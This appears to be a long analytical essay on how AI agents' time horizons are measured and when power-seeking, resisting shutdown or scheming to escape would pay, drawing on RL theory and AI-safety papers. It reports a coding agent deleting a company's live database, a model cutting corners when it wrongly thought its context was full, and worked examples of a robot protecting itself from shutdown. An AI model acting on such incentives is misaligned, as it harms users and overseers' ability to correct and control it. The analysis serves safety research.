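Reinforcement learning counts the horizon in decision steps, because the discount factor, γ, applies once per step. The weights of successive rewards (1, γ, γ² and so on) add up to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, so the agent's entire future carries as much weight as 100 undiscounted steps. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, use 1/(1 − γ) as a rule of thumb for the horizon in steps. Multiplying it by the length of a step in seconds, Δt, gives the horizon in seconds.

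A designer can instead discount by the second. At a rate of ρ per second, a reward that is t seconds away has a weight of exp(−ρt), and the horizon is about 1/ρ seconds. Each step lasts Δt seconds, so the matching discount factor per step is

γ = exp(−ρΔt)

Shorter steps bring this γ closer to 1, because less time passes during each one. The horizon in steps is then about 1/(ρΔt), which grows as the steps get shorter.

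The next table works through an example for an agent that starts at one step per second and then becomes 100 times faster.

| What the designer fixes | One step per second | 100 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 per step | 100 steps, or 100 seconds | 100 steps, or 1 second |
| ρ = 0.01 per second | 100 steps, or 100 seconds | 10,000 steps, or 100 seconds |

At the original speed, an observer could not tell the two agents apart. After the speed-up, the agent whose horizon is counted in steps looks only one second ahead, while the agent whose horizon is counted in clock time can pursue a plan 10,000 steps long, because a faster agent takes more steps per second.

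Developers have good reasons not to leave an agent's horizon fixed in steps, although this may seem safer because the agent becomes more myopic in clock time as it gets faster. An agent with a one-second horizon would see no point in sending an email and waiting for the reply. Tallec and colleagues treat the effect as a defect, warning that an agent with a fixed γ becomes "increasingly short-sighted" as its steps shorten. They adjust γ so that the horizon stays constant in physical time. That is sensible engineering for a robot, but it turns a step-counted horizon into a clock-counted one, which covers more steps as the agent gets faster.

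*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a real case of this conversion. OpenAI trained agents to play Dota 2, a team battle game that can last for tens of thousands of steps. The paper gives the horizon as Δt/(1 − γ), where Δt is the length of a step (0.133 seconds) and γ is the discount factor. A γ of about 0.9993 produced a horizon of 180 seconds, or roughly 1,350 steps. If the agents had made decisions ten times as often with the same γ, their horizon would have fallen to 18 seconds. OpenAI also continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons. The agent won more often with each increase, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller. A developer who wants a capable agent therefore has a reason to lengthen its horizon, whichever unit is used.

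Rewards need converting as well. Suppose an agent earns one point per step for as long as it controls some extra computers, and its discount rate is 0.01 per second. At one step per second, keeping the computers indefinitely is worth about 100 points. At 100 steps per second, it is worth about 10,000, even though the horizon is still 100 seconds. If taking the computers carried a one-off penalty of 1,000 points, only the faster agent would find it worthwhile. Tallec and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each reward by the length of the step, so that points accrue per second.

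De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that physical systems run continuously and keep changing while an agent decides. A controller's designer must therefore choose how long each step lasts. De Asis and Sutton find that naively applying a step-based method to these steps leaves a mismatch with the reward as defined in continuous time.

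### Where a discounted horizon ends

A discounted horizon has no sharp cutoff, whichever unit is used. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines the effective horizon as the time by which half of the remaining weight has passed. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that takes 69 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the span that holds all but a small fraction ε of the weight, where the user chooses ε. If ε is 1%, the same agent has a horizon of 459 steps. The rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ), gives 100.

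These three definitions describe the same preferences, so "a horizon of 100 steps" could be off by a factor of four or five under another definition. The agent still gives some weight to rewards beyond all three horizons. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about one part in 23,000 of its weight, and a large enough reward would outweigh that discount. An agent that gave no weight to anything after step 100 would be safer in this respect, because no later reward could influence its choices, however large.

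### One action can run for a year

A horizon counted in actions is hard to interpret because an action has no standard size. An agent can type one command that schedules a program to run every night for a year, and the log will record a single action. Counting actions still seems attractive because actions are how an agent affects the world, and a log of commands and messages is easier to inspect than a record of everything the agent considered.

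This problem is easy to miss in the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, which assumes that every action takes exactly one step. In a semi-Markov decision process, actions can last for different lengths of time. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) motivates the idea with the example of someone planning a journey to a distant city. The traveller decides whether to go, whether to fly or drive, and whether to call a taxi. Calling the taxi involves finding a telephone and dialling each digit, and even lifting the receiver takes a series of muscle contractions. The trip can therefore be counted as one decision or thousands, depending on how finely it is described.

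They use the word "option" for a course of action with three parts: the situations in which the agent can start it, a rule for what to do while it lasts, and a condition for stopping. Opening a door is an option, and so is a single muscle twitch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the value of choosing an option o in state s, if it lasts k steps, as

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

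Here r₁ to rₖ are the rewards that arrive while the option runs, s′ is the state in which it ends, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. E is the average over possible outcomes, including how long the option takes. The important part is γᵏ, which discounts the future by the option's full duration. With durations in seconds, the discount factor for an option lasting τ seconds would be exp(−ρτ).

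Suppose an agent discounts by 0.99 per second and starts a program that will deliver a reward in an hour. If the designer counts the launch as one step, the reward keeps 99% of its weight. Under the semi-Markov rule, its weight is 0.99 to the power of 3,600, which is less than one part in a thousand trillion, so the reward would have almost no effect on the agent's choices. Counting by actions would therefore make an agent with an intended horizon of under two minutes give nearly full weight to a reward an hour away, or a year away if the program ran that long.

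The semi-Markov rule corrects only the agent's preferences, so a program the agent starts can keep running after the agent's horizon ends. An agent that cares only about the next 100 seconds might start a long-running program because that is the easiest way to get something it wants in that time, then leave it running because stopping it would bring the agent no benefit.

One brief action can also cause harm, even if it leaves no program running. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the account of Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS. A coding agent sent one request to the company's cloud provider and deleted its live database along with the backups stored there. The outage lasted 30 hours, about 12,000 times as long as the deletion. Neither a one-action limit nor a ten-second limit would have prevented the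 deletion.

### Dividing up the same behaviour

Decision steps avoid part of this problem, because an agent supervising a program keeps taking steps while the program runs. But the number of steps still depends on where one step ends and the next begins.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated agent in a building of four rooms. The agent can move one cell at a time or use ready-made options that take it from anywhere in a room to a doorway. A planning program estimates each cell's value by spreading information outwards from the goal, one round at a time. After two rounds of planning with single-cell moves, it has no useful values for most of the building. With the doorway options and a goal in one of the doorways, two rounds are enough to give accurate values for every cell.

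The discount factor was 0.9 per single-cell move throughout, so the agent's goal horizon never changed, but its two planning steps reached much farther. A safety rule that let an agent plan only two steps ahead would therefore do little unless it also listed what counts as a step. A coding agent with a single command for "test and publish the site" can plan further ahead in two steps than one that must plan every file operation, and agents can write such commands for themselves.

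Semi-Markov processes do not settle how to count decision steps either. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of this branch of reinforcement learning, notes that the formalism relies on the agent following each option to its end before it chooses again. That assumption fails if the agent can stop an option partway, which is often useful. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than it planned by switching when a better option appears. Suppose an agent starts an hour-long program and checks once a minute whether to stop it. If it never stops the program, its log shows one external action, about 60 decisions to do nothing, and no changes to the plan.

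Steps can also be too short. Tallec and colleagues prove that as steps become shorter, the effect of each choice on the total reward shrinks in proportion. In the limit, comparing the values of individual actions gives no information about which is best, and in their experiments two standard learning methods failed when the steps were very short. People who review an agent's work one action at a time could have a similar problem. If an agent makes a major change through a thousand tiny edits, each edit may look too small to object to.

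For agents built on language models, the smallest unit for counting a horizon is the token. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares tokens with turns. A turn is a complete output, such as a search query or a command, after which the environment responds. The paper proves that a run has the same total reward whether it is described in tokens or in turns if γ = 1, meaning that later rewards are not discounted. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* likewise finds no difference between ordinary and semi-Markov processes for episodic tasks, which researchers often treat without discounting.

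A discount factor of 0.99 per turn leaves 99% of a reward's weight after one turn, while the same factor per token leaves about 5% after a turn of 300 tokens. An agent that discounted per token would also become more short-sighted whenever it wrote more, even if it was making the same decisions.

Ren and colleagues also found evidence that turns are the more natural unit. They examined 2,048 runs of a search agent, averaging about eight turns each, in which a second network estimated how well each run was going. In the median run, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in those estimates. The estimated prospects of success changed mostly when the agent received a response from its environment, and much less while it was writing. Their training method therefore reduces credit for the final result once per turn, regardless of how many tokens the turn contains.

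### Tokens and total computation

Tokens are a useful unit because a machine can count them exactly. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses them as a clock for testing agents in video games. A model's writing time is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token, so the game advances after every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen a move. This keeps the results from depending on which chips ran the model.

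A token count doesn't depend on hardware speed, which is useful in a laboratory but means that the count alone can't show how much real time has passed. At the 62 tokens per second listed for Claude Fable 5.1, 4,000 tokens take a little over a minute. If the hardware became ten times faster, they would take about six seconds, with no change in the count. Token counts are also unreliable for comparing models. Wen and colleagues warn that models divide text into tokens differently, so the same token allowance may not allow the same amount of thought.

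*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of clock to show that an agent's steps can fail to match the world's steps. Most language-model agents learn in settings that pause until they act, so a step has no fixed length and the agent isn't penalized for deliberating longer. The researchers trained an agent this way on two games, one of them about crossing a busy road, and then let the games advance every 50 tokens. The agent lost at least 97% of its reward, and the game often advanced several steps before the agent finished one decision step.

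A limit on computation also differs from a limit on time when several agents work at once. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a main agent that could delegate to as many as 20 helpers. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much and raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well. Delegation helped more on hard tasks, partly because the teams checked their work more. Since total computation can rise severalfold without making the work much better, it is a poor measure of how strategic an agent's behaviour is.

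Delegation also makes step limits less reliable. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which each helper has its own limit on rounds of work. Suppose the main agent and every helper may each take 50 steps. If the main agent uses each step to start a helper and waits for the result before continuing, the chain can include 2,550 steps without any agent exceeding its limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers cap each helper's steps, tokens and clock time, and also give the whole group a shared budget. The shared budget closes this particular gap because delegating a task no longer increases the total number of steps allowed.

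### Hutter's search for a natural horizon

If every unit is partly arbitrary, theory might still supply a horizon that isn't. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, looked for one while developing AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn to act well in a very wide range of environments. No computer could run AIXI exactly. In each cycle, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. The horizon is a number of cycles, and Hutter calls the choice of that number the model's only significant arbitrariness.

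People usually don't know in advance how long they will run an agent, since that depends on how well it works. This makes the agent's lifetime, the obvious candidate, hard to use as the horizon. Discounting by a constant factor γ removes the need for an end date, but as Hutter writes, "Every damping introduces a time scale," and here that scale is 1/(1 − γ), a new arbitrary length.

An infinite horizon avoids choosing a unit but can produce absurd behaviour. Hutter imagines an agent that can earn s² days of holiday by first working s days in a row. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100. One that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working another day, so it never stops working and never gets any reward. Hutter writes that "immortal agents are lazy", where being lazy means putting off the reward.

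A short horizon that moves forward with the agent can fail in a similar way. In a later paper, Hutter describes a reward that the agent can claim only once and that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 the longer it waits. An agent that always looks two cycles ahead never claims the reward, because in every cycle it expects a larger one if it waits one more. An agent with a fixed final cycle claims it at the end. So "ten minutes" is ambiguous even once the unit is settled. It could mean ten minutes from the present moment or a countdown to a fixed time, and an agent with the moving version will care at 3:06 about things it was ignoring at 3:00.

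Hutter suggests a horizon that grows with the agent's age. If the weight of a reward falls as a power of the cycle number, an agent in cycle k looks roughly k cycles ahead. Hutter observes that people seem to do something similar, since someone aged k usually doesn't plan more than about k years ahead.

Under Hutter's proposal, an agent that has run for k cycles looks k cycles ahead. At any steady speed, an agent that has run for a day therefore has a horizon of about a day, though a faster agent takes more steps within that day. But the horizon keeps growing as the agent runs. After a year of continuous operation, the agent would care about the next year, which is long enough for many of the slow routes to power that a short horizon was supposed to rule out. Because the horizon depends on the length of the agent's history, developers would have to erase that history to make the agent short-sighted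 again.

Hutter reaches no firm conclusion. The choice might hardly matter as long as the horizon is long enough, or it might turn out to be a central problem for any AI that plans. The first possibility is plausible for an ideal agent in a world that pauses between cycles. It doesn't help much with a safety argument, which requires an upper limit on the horizon, because Hutter was looking for a horizon long enough to perform well.

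### Matching the unit to the question

Seconds are the right unit for asking whether people could intervene. Suppose the staff responsible for the website agent need five minutes to notice a problem and shut the agent down. At one step every ten seconds, they could interrupt a 60-step plan halfway through. After the tenfold speed-up, the agent finishes the plan in one minute, four minutes before the staff could stop it. The plan has 60 steps in both cases, so counting steps doesn't show this difference.

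Steps are more informative about strategic depth. A chess player who looks five moves ahead plans to the same depth whether the game lasts ten minutes or is played by post over a year. The depth needed depends on the task. Hutter remarks that a horizon of five is enough for noughts and crosses but certainly not for chess. The rules of chess define a move, but office work has no such rules, so counting its steps requires an agreed way to divide it. Turns are a reasonable choice for language-model agents, since each ends with new information from outside. As in the DNA search, the relevant count is the longest chain of dependent turns, however many helpers work in parallel.

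Neither unit is suitable for measuring harm, which depends on what an action changes, how long the change lasts, and whether anyone can reverse it. Hutter gives losing an arm as an example of a mistake that can't be undone, although much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. The PocketOS deletion was short by every count in the table above, so a check on what the agent was able to delete would have been more useful than any limit on its horizon.

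A claim that a fast agent is myopic therefore needs at least two numbers, a length of time and a maximum rate of steps. "Ten minutes, at no more than six steps a minute" describes the original website agent. If faster hardware let the agent take 600 steps in ten minutes, that description would no longer apply, but "ten minutes" alone would still be true.

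## How long must a horizon be before seeking power pays?

Seeking power is worthwhile once an agent's horizon is long enough for it to gain the power and then make up for the time spent gaining it. If the power would double the agent's output, the horizon must be more than twice the time needed to get it. A faster agent needs less time, so a horizon that is too short for a slower agent can be long enough for a faster one. The threshold also depends on the chance of failure and on how much the agent's goal benefits from extra power.

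### A simple threshold

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent has a horizon of H hours and produces one unit of whatever it values each hour, so it produces H units if it only works. It could instead spend the first a hours gaining power, such as access to more computers, and then work m times as fast for the remaining H − a hours. Seeking power pays when

m(H − a) > H

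which is the same as

H > a·m/(m − 1)

The right-hand side equals a + a/(m − 1), the time needed to gain the power plus the time needed to catch up on the missed work.

| How much faster the agent works afterwards (m) | Horizon above which seeking power pays |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 11a |
| 1.5 times | 3a |
| 2 times | 2a |
| 10 times | 1.1a |
| No limit | a |

The last row shows the argument from myopia in its simplest form. If the horizon is no longer than *a*, even unlimited power would arrive too late to use.

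But small values of a are common. Carlsmith observes that most people will never try to start a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The agents learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them, although they were rewarded only for hiding or for finding the other team. Controlling the ramps helped them within the game, so they could benefit from it without a long horizon.

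The same comparison applies to an agent that discounts the future smoothly. If gaining power takes k decision steps, and the agent would otherwise earn one point per step indefinitely, seeking power yields more reward when γᵏ·m > 1. For k = 100 and m = 2, γ must exceed about 0.993, which is a horizon of about 145 steps by the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ). An agent with a sharp cutoff would need a horizon of more than 200 steps. The discounting agent's threshold is lower because it gives some weight to rewards beyond its nominal horizon.

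### When the attempt can fail

Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability q, and failure leaves the agent with nothing because people catch it and shut it down. Its expected output is then qm(H − a), and the threshold becomes

H > a·qm/(qm − 1)

If qm is 1 or less, no horizon is long enough to make seeking power worthwhile. If success would double the agent's output, an 80% chance is worth taking when the horizon is longer than about 2.7a, but a 50% chance is never worth taking. If success would make the agent ten times as productive, a 20% chance is worth taking at any horizon longer than 2a.

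If the agent loses only the time it spent on a failed attempt and can return to ordinary work, its expected output per remaining hour is 1 + q(m − 1), which is greater than 1 however small q is. A 50% chance of doubling its output is then worth taking at any horizon longer than 3a. Catching failed attempts and ending the run can therefore remove an incentive to seek power that would otherwise exist at long horizons.

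*Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a related point about AI systems that might behave well in training in order to escape later. The harder escape is, the less reason they have to prepare for it, especially if they have other things they want to do. Prisoners likewise have less reason to plan an escape from a more secure prison.

### How speed lowers the threshold

The time needed to gain power has two parts:

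a = (thinking time at human speed)/s + waiting time

Suppose gaining power takes 40 hours of human-speed thought and 2 hours of waiting, and doubles the agent's output. The threshold is then 2a. The last column of the table gives this threshold in subjective time.

| Speed ratio (s) | Time to gain power | Threshold in clock time | Threshold in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 hours | 84 hours | 84 hours |
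| 10 | 6 hours | 12 hours | 120 hours |
| 40 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 240 hours |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 480 hours |
| No limit | 2 hours | 4 hours | No limit |

The agent's ordinary work also speeds up, but if its work with the extra power speeds up by the same factor, the rate of work cancels out of the comparison.

The booking agent from the first section, which has a time horizon of eight hours, would have no reason to seek this kind of power at a speed ratio of 10, where the threshold is 12 hours. A fast mode that made it 2.5 times faster would lower the threshold to 7.2 hours, and the agent would then have a reason to seek it.

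In this example, waiting sets a minimum horizon of four hours, so an agent with a three-hour horizon would not find the plan worthwhile at any speed. In general, the minimum is the waiting time multiplied by m/(m − 1). The waiting time depends on how many responses the plan needs from the outside world, as in the loop formula.

Speed has the opposite effect on an agent whose horizon is fixed in subjective time. An agent that looks 100 subjective hours ahead would seek this power at human speed, where the threshold is 84 hours. If it ran more than five times as fast as a person, it would not, because the two hours of waiting would take up too much of its horizon.

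An AI may also have to wait for an opportunity to seek power. *Scheming AIs* imagines an AI that wants gold coins over the next six months but could not escape human control for at least a year. It has no reason to scheme, because escape would come too late to get it more coins. If AI progress were fast, though, the opportunity might come much sooner, even if the AI itself ran no faster. In the threshold model, an opportunity three months away would be worth preparing for if escape more than doubled the rate at which the AI could collect coins.

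### The laundry robot

One example from discussions of time-limited agents is a robot that folds laundry and cares only about the next ten minutes. If taking over the world would require at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. But spending two minutes to protect itself from being switched off would be worthwhile if it thought there was more than a 20% chance that someone would otherwise shut it down early.

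The 20% is the fraction of its horizon that the robot would have to give up. If it protects itself, it has eight minutes left for folding. If it doesn't, it gets the full ten minutes with probability 1 − p and, assuming that an early shutdown would cost it everything, nothing with probability p. Protection is better when

8 > 10(1 − p)

which means p > 0.2. In the threshold model, protection multiplies the robot's expected output per minute by m = 1/(1 − p), and the threshold simplifies to a/p. Two minutes divided by 20% is ten minutes.

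The required probability depends on when the shutdown would come. If it were equally likely to come at any moment in the ten minutes, the robot would get some folding done first, and someone might switch it off while it was still trying to protect itself, so the required probability would rise to about 59%. If the shutdown could come only in the last two minutes, the robot would never gain by protecting itself.

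Speed matters more for this small step than for the takeover. If the two minutes were all thinking time, a robot ten times as fast would need only 12 seconds, and under the original assumption a 2% chance of early shutdown would justify them. The day-long takeover would fit into ten minutes only if almost none of the day was spent waiting. A fast agent with a short horizon will therefore probably have reason to resist interruption well before it has any reason to attempt something larger.

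### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The threshold model simply assumes that power helps the agent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, investigated mathematically when this is true for most goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function R gives each state a reward. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

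V is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and E averages over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the reward of the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state is therefore powerful if the agent could do well from there under many different goals.

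To say what "most" goals favour, they shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if it is the best choice in at least as many shuffles as the alternative. The table shows which of their conclusions depend on the discount factor.

| Conclusion | Discount factors covered |
|---|---|
| A state has at least as much power as another if its options include a copy of the other's options (Proposition 6.6) | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
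| An action that keeps more options open in this sense tends to bring more power and to be optimal, if the agent cannot reach the same states by other routes (Proposition 6.9) | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| A state from which the agent can settle into more long-run patterns of behaviour tends to have more power (Proposition 6.12) | γ = 1 |
| Optimal agents tend to end up in larger sets of such patterns, and so tend to avoid shutdown (Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14) | γ = 1 |
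| An action that brings strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so at slightly lower values | γ close enough to 1 |
| Optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others | γ near 1, as a conjecture |

The first two results cover every discount factor but apply to few environments, because they require one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other. The copy must match in timing too, since a delay changes how much a reward is worth. Turner and colleagues call these symmetries hard to satisfy. At γ = 0, where an agent cares only about the next reward, the results can also amount to a tie. In their main example, such an agent is equally likely to prefer the side with more options or the side with fewer, if the same random process assigns rewards everywhere.

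At γ = 1 the agent cares about its average reward over an endless future, so rewards it collects before settling into its final pattern no longer matter. This makes the theorems much easier to apply. In Pac-Man, for example, a ghost that catches the player leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Under most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes, avoiding the ghost is better. The same reasoning applies to an agent that people can switch off.

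The shutdown result therefore does not cover a short-sighted agent. The extension to values of γ near 1 shows only that an action still brings more power. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to show that optimal agents still tend to choose that action. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment.

An action can bring more power without being the best choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east to one with power 2/3. When rewards are drawn at random, going north is optimal only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour.

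Under this definition, a short-sighted agent can also have reason to seek a different kind of power, which is control it can use immediately. Suppose position A offers a choice of three states on the next step, after which every path leads to the same final state. Position B offers no choice on the next step, but a choice of three final states afterwards. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, A has more power when γ is below one half and B has more when γ is above it. At γ = 0.2, A's power is 0.70 and B's is 0.55. At γ = 0.9, A's is about 0.53 and B's is about 0.73.

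Unless designers adjust γ, an agent's speed doesn't affect which of these theorems apply. To keep a faster agent's horizon constant in clock time, they must raise γ towards 1, where the results about shutdown become relevant.

### Later formal work

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that training gave the agent a goal picked at random from those that fit its behaviour so far. The agent receives the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly.

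They add up the agent's future visits to each of those other states, discounting later visits. If the total for a state is greater than 1, swapping that state's reward with the shutdown reward turns a goal that favoured shutdown into one that favours carrying on. If n states meet this condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine such states would make it at least 90%.

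A higher discount factor lets more states qualify. If an agent first reaches a state on step d and then stays there, its discounted visits add up to γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ). A state one step away qualifies at any γ above 0, a state ten steps away only above about 0.83, and a state a hundred steps away only above about 0.97. So even a fairly short-sighted agent may avoid shutdown if staying on lets it reach a qualifying state within a few steps. The result relies on strong assumptions, including that once the agent is in the new situation, it can't reach any state it saw in training.

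*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops discounting. Its agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome. One position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If that range is wider in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position. The size of the risk it will accept depends on its preferences, so the result does not give values for m and q. The paper leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure would be very bad for it.

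The same paper also shows why general rankings of power fail. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which lets it rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. No single ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices.

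*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* adds that such theorems do not establish how much power an agent would pursue. For example, most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The threshold model also has separate values of a, m and q for each kind of power, so an agent may have good reason to avoid a shutdown but no reason to attempt a takeover.

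### Goals that need little power

Extra power is worth little to an agent that can almost fully achieve its goal without it. Suppose an agent wants a computation to be correct and is already 99% sure of the answer. Perfect power could only raise its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so m is about 1.01. Seeking power is then worthwhile only if it takes less than a hundredth of the agent's horizon, and a 1% risk of ruining everything would cancel the gain.

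*Scheming AIs* uses the example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip. In principle, it could always use more resources to make spare paperclips or check that the first one exists. But if it can make a dozen paperclips now, a small chance of taking over the world later is unlikely to be worth pursuing. Stories in which a superintelligence takes over the galaxy to check its work make more sense if it faces no obstacles or trade-offs, but an AI that people can still control would face both.

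An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time might expect to make a dozen before people modify it, but 10⁷⁰ after a takeover. Even a minute chance of success could then justify the attempt. A short horizon also helps by limiting how much the AI could gain, because it could make only so many paperclips in ten minutes, however powerful it became.

Modest goals are not always safe, though. If the AI wants just one paperclip but can't make any in its current situation, ordinary work is worth nothing to it. The multiplier m is then enormous, and *Scheming AIs* accepts that scheming might be its best strategy. What matters is how much better the AI could do with power than without it, which depends on its circumstances as well as its goal.

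### Short horizons can encourage gambling

A short horizon can also make an agent more reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that must stop when a limited budget runs out. Such an agent can lose no more than its remaining budget, but the people it works for may lose more.

In their example, the budget is a user's patience, and an AI assistant chooses between three replies.

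| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average as the assistant sees it, with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average. With one round left, however, the assistant chooses the extreme one, since a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not change its choice. With many rounds ahead and little patience left, the assistant asks for more detail, because staying in the conversation is worth more than a quick gain. In the numerical comparison, the agent stopped taking the risky action at some horizon between 100 and 200 steps.

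The threshold model limits losses in a similar way. It assigns a failed attempt a value of zero, however much the attempt harms other people. An agent near the end of its horizon has little left to gain from ordinary work, so it risks little by making a quick attempt that could succeed before the horizon ends.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume a perfectly rational agent that has a single resource and knows all the probabilities, so their result shows a possible incentive and does not predict how often real systems will gamble. They also count the horizon in steps, and a faster agent takes more steps in the same amount of time. Speeding up an agent with a small budget and a horizon fixed in clock time would therefore tend to reduce its incentive to gamble and increase its incentive to keep itself running.

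## Do AI agents follow the clock or their own steps?

AI agents without a clock judge how much time has passed from their own activity and any clues they find, and they often get it badly wrong. When they have a clock, some of today's agents work for close to the requested time, while others mostly take as long as the task needs. An agent can act on a ten-minute horizon only if it can tell when ten minutes have passed, but an agent that keeps time well may still care about what happens after that.

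### A budget of 100 clicks

Developers train agents in episodes, which are scored stretches of activity. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith defines an episode as the period of calendar time in which an action's consequences can still affect how training changes the model. But while a model's goals are forming, it may measure time in units natural to its computation, such as tokens, turns or simulation steps, rather than in calendar time. These units are called model time.

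For example, a personal assistant might learn in training that it has 100 clicks or keystrokes for each task. Carlsmith leaves open how long that budget would last in the real world. Training can pause and restart, a simulation can run at different speeds, and a user can take hours to reply, all without using up any clicks or keystrokes.

Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes it more likely that a model's goals will extend past the end of the episode. A goal confined to the episode has to end at some point in calendar time, and a model that does not measure calendar time has no obvious way to set that limit. He also suspects that goals have no time limit by default. A model that gets five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still care afterward whether anyone solves it.

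He gives reasons on the other side too. Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about later consequences, and it penalises such concern whenever it lowers the model's reward within the episode. If the model spent its five minutes writing to the world to plead for a solution sometime in the next century, it would score badly. Some goals also need no time limit. A model might want its answer to be honest without caring about the answer's consequences.

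### What happens to the budget at higher speed

A step budget could also have the opposite effect, because a faster agent uses it up sooner. Suppose the assistant made one click every six seconds in training, so 100 clicks took ten minutes. The table shows how long the same budget might last afterwards.

| How the assistant works after training | Time that 100 clicks take |
|---|---|
| At the same speed, without waiting | 10 minutes |
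| Ten times as fast, without waiting | 1 minute |
| Ten times as fast, with a day's wait for a person after every tenth click | About 10 days |

When the assistant works only with computers, extra speed keeps its horizon well inside the original ten minutes, but waiting for people stretches the budget to days. The same assistant could therefore have a one-minute horizon while repairing a program and a ten-day horizon while organising a conference. Carlsmith's uncertainty doesn't always lengthen horizons, but the long cases matter more because a safety argument depends on the horizon staying short in every job.

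Training also corrects a horizon that is too short more reliably than one that is too long. A model whose horizon is shorter than the episode misses rewards that arrive near the end, so training pushes it to look further ahead. If the horizon is too long, the model loses reward only when its concern for the later future changes what it does within the episode, and otherwise training doesn't correct it. This asymmetry gives Carlsmith's conclusion some support even for agents whose budgets shrink as they speed up.

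The assistant might also convert its budget into clock time. If it learned that its training episodes had lasted ten minutes and adopted that as its limit, speeding it up would let it make more clicks in those ten minutes but wouldn't shorten its horizon.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has already worked to something like a budget in model time, counted in tokens. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, observed that the model kept track of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. As the window filled up, the model summarised its progress and became more decisive about finishing. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed the window was nearly full, even when plenty of room remained.

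### Guessing the time without a clock

*Why can't agents tell the time?*, a post on the programming blog PHP Boy Scout (2026), describes an agent with a 90-minute limit for a job. Four minutes in, the agent reported that it had used about fifty minutes. The blog's author suspects that it had never looked at a clock.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, traces such errors to missing information. A language model has learned how long people take over many tasks, and a developer can give it the current time. But it cannot observe its own writing speed. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer, and the text available to the model would be the same either way.

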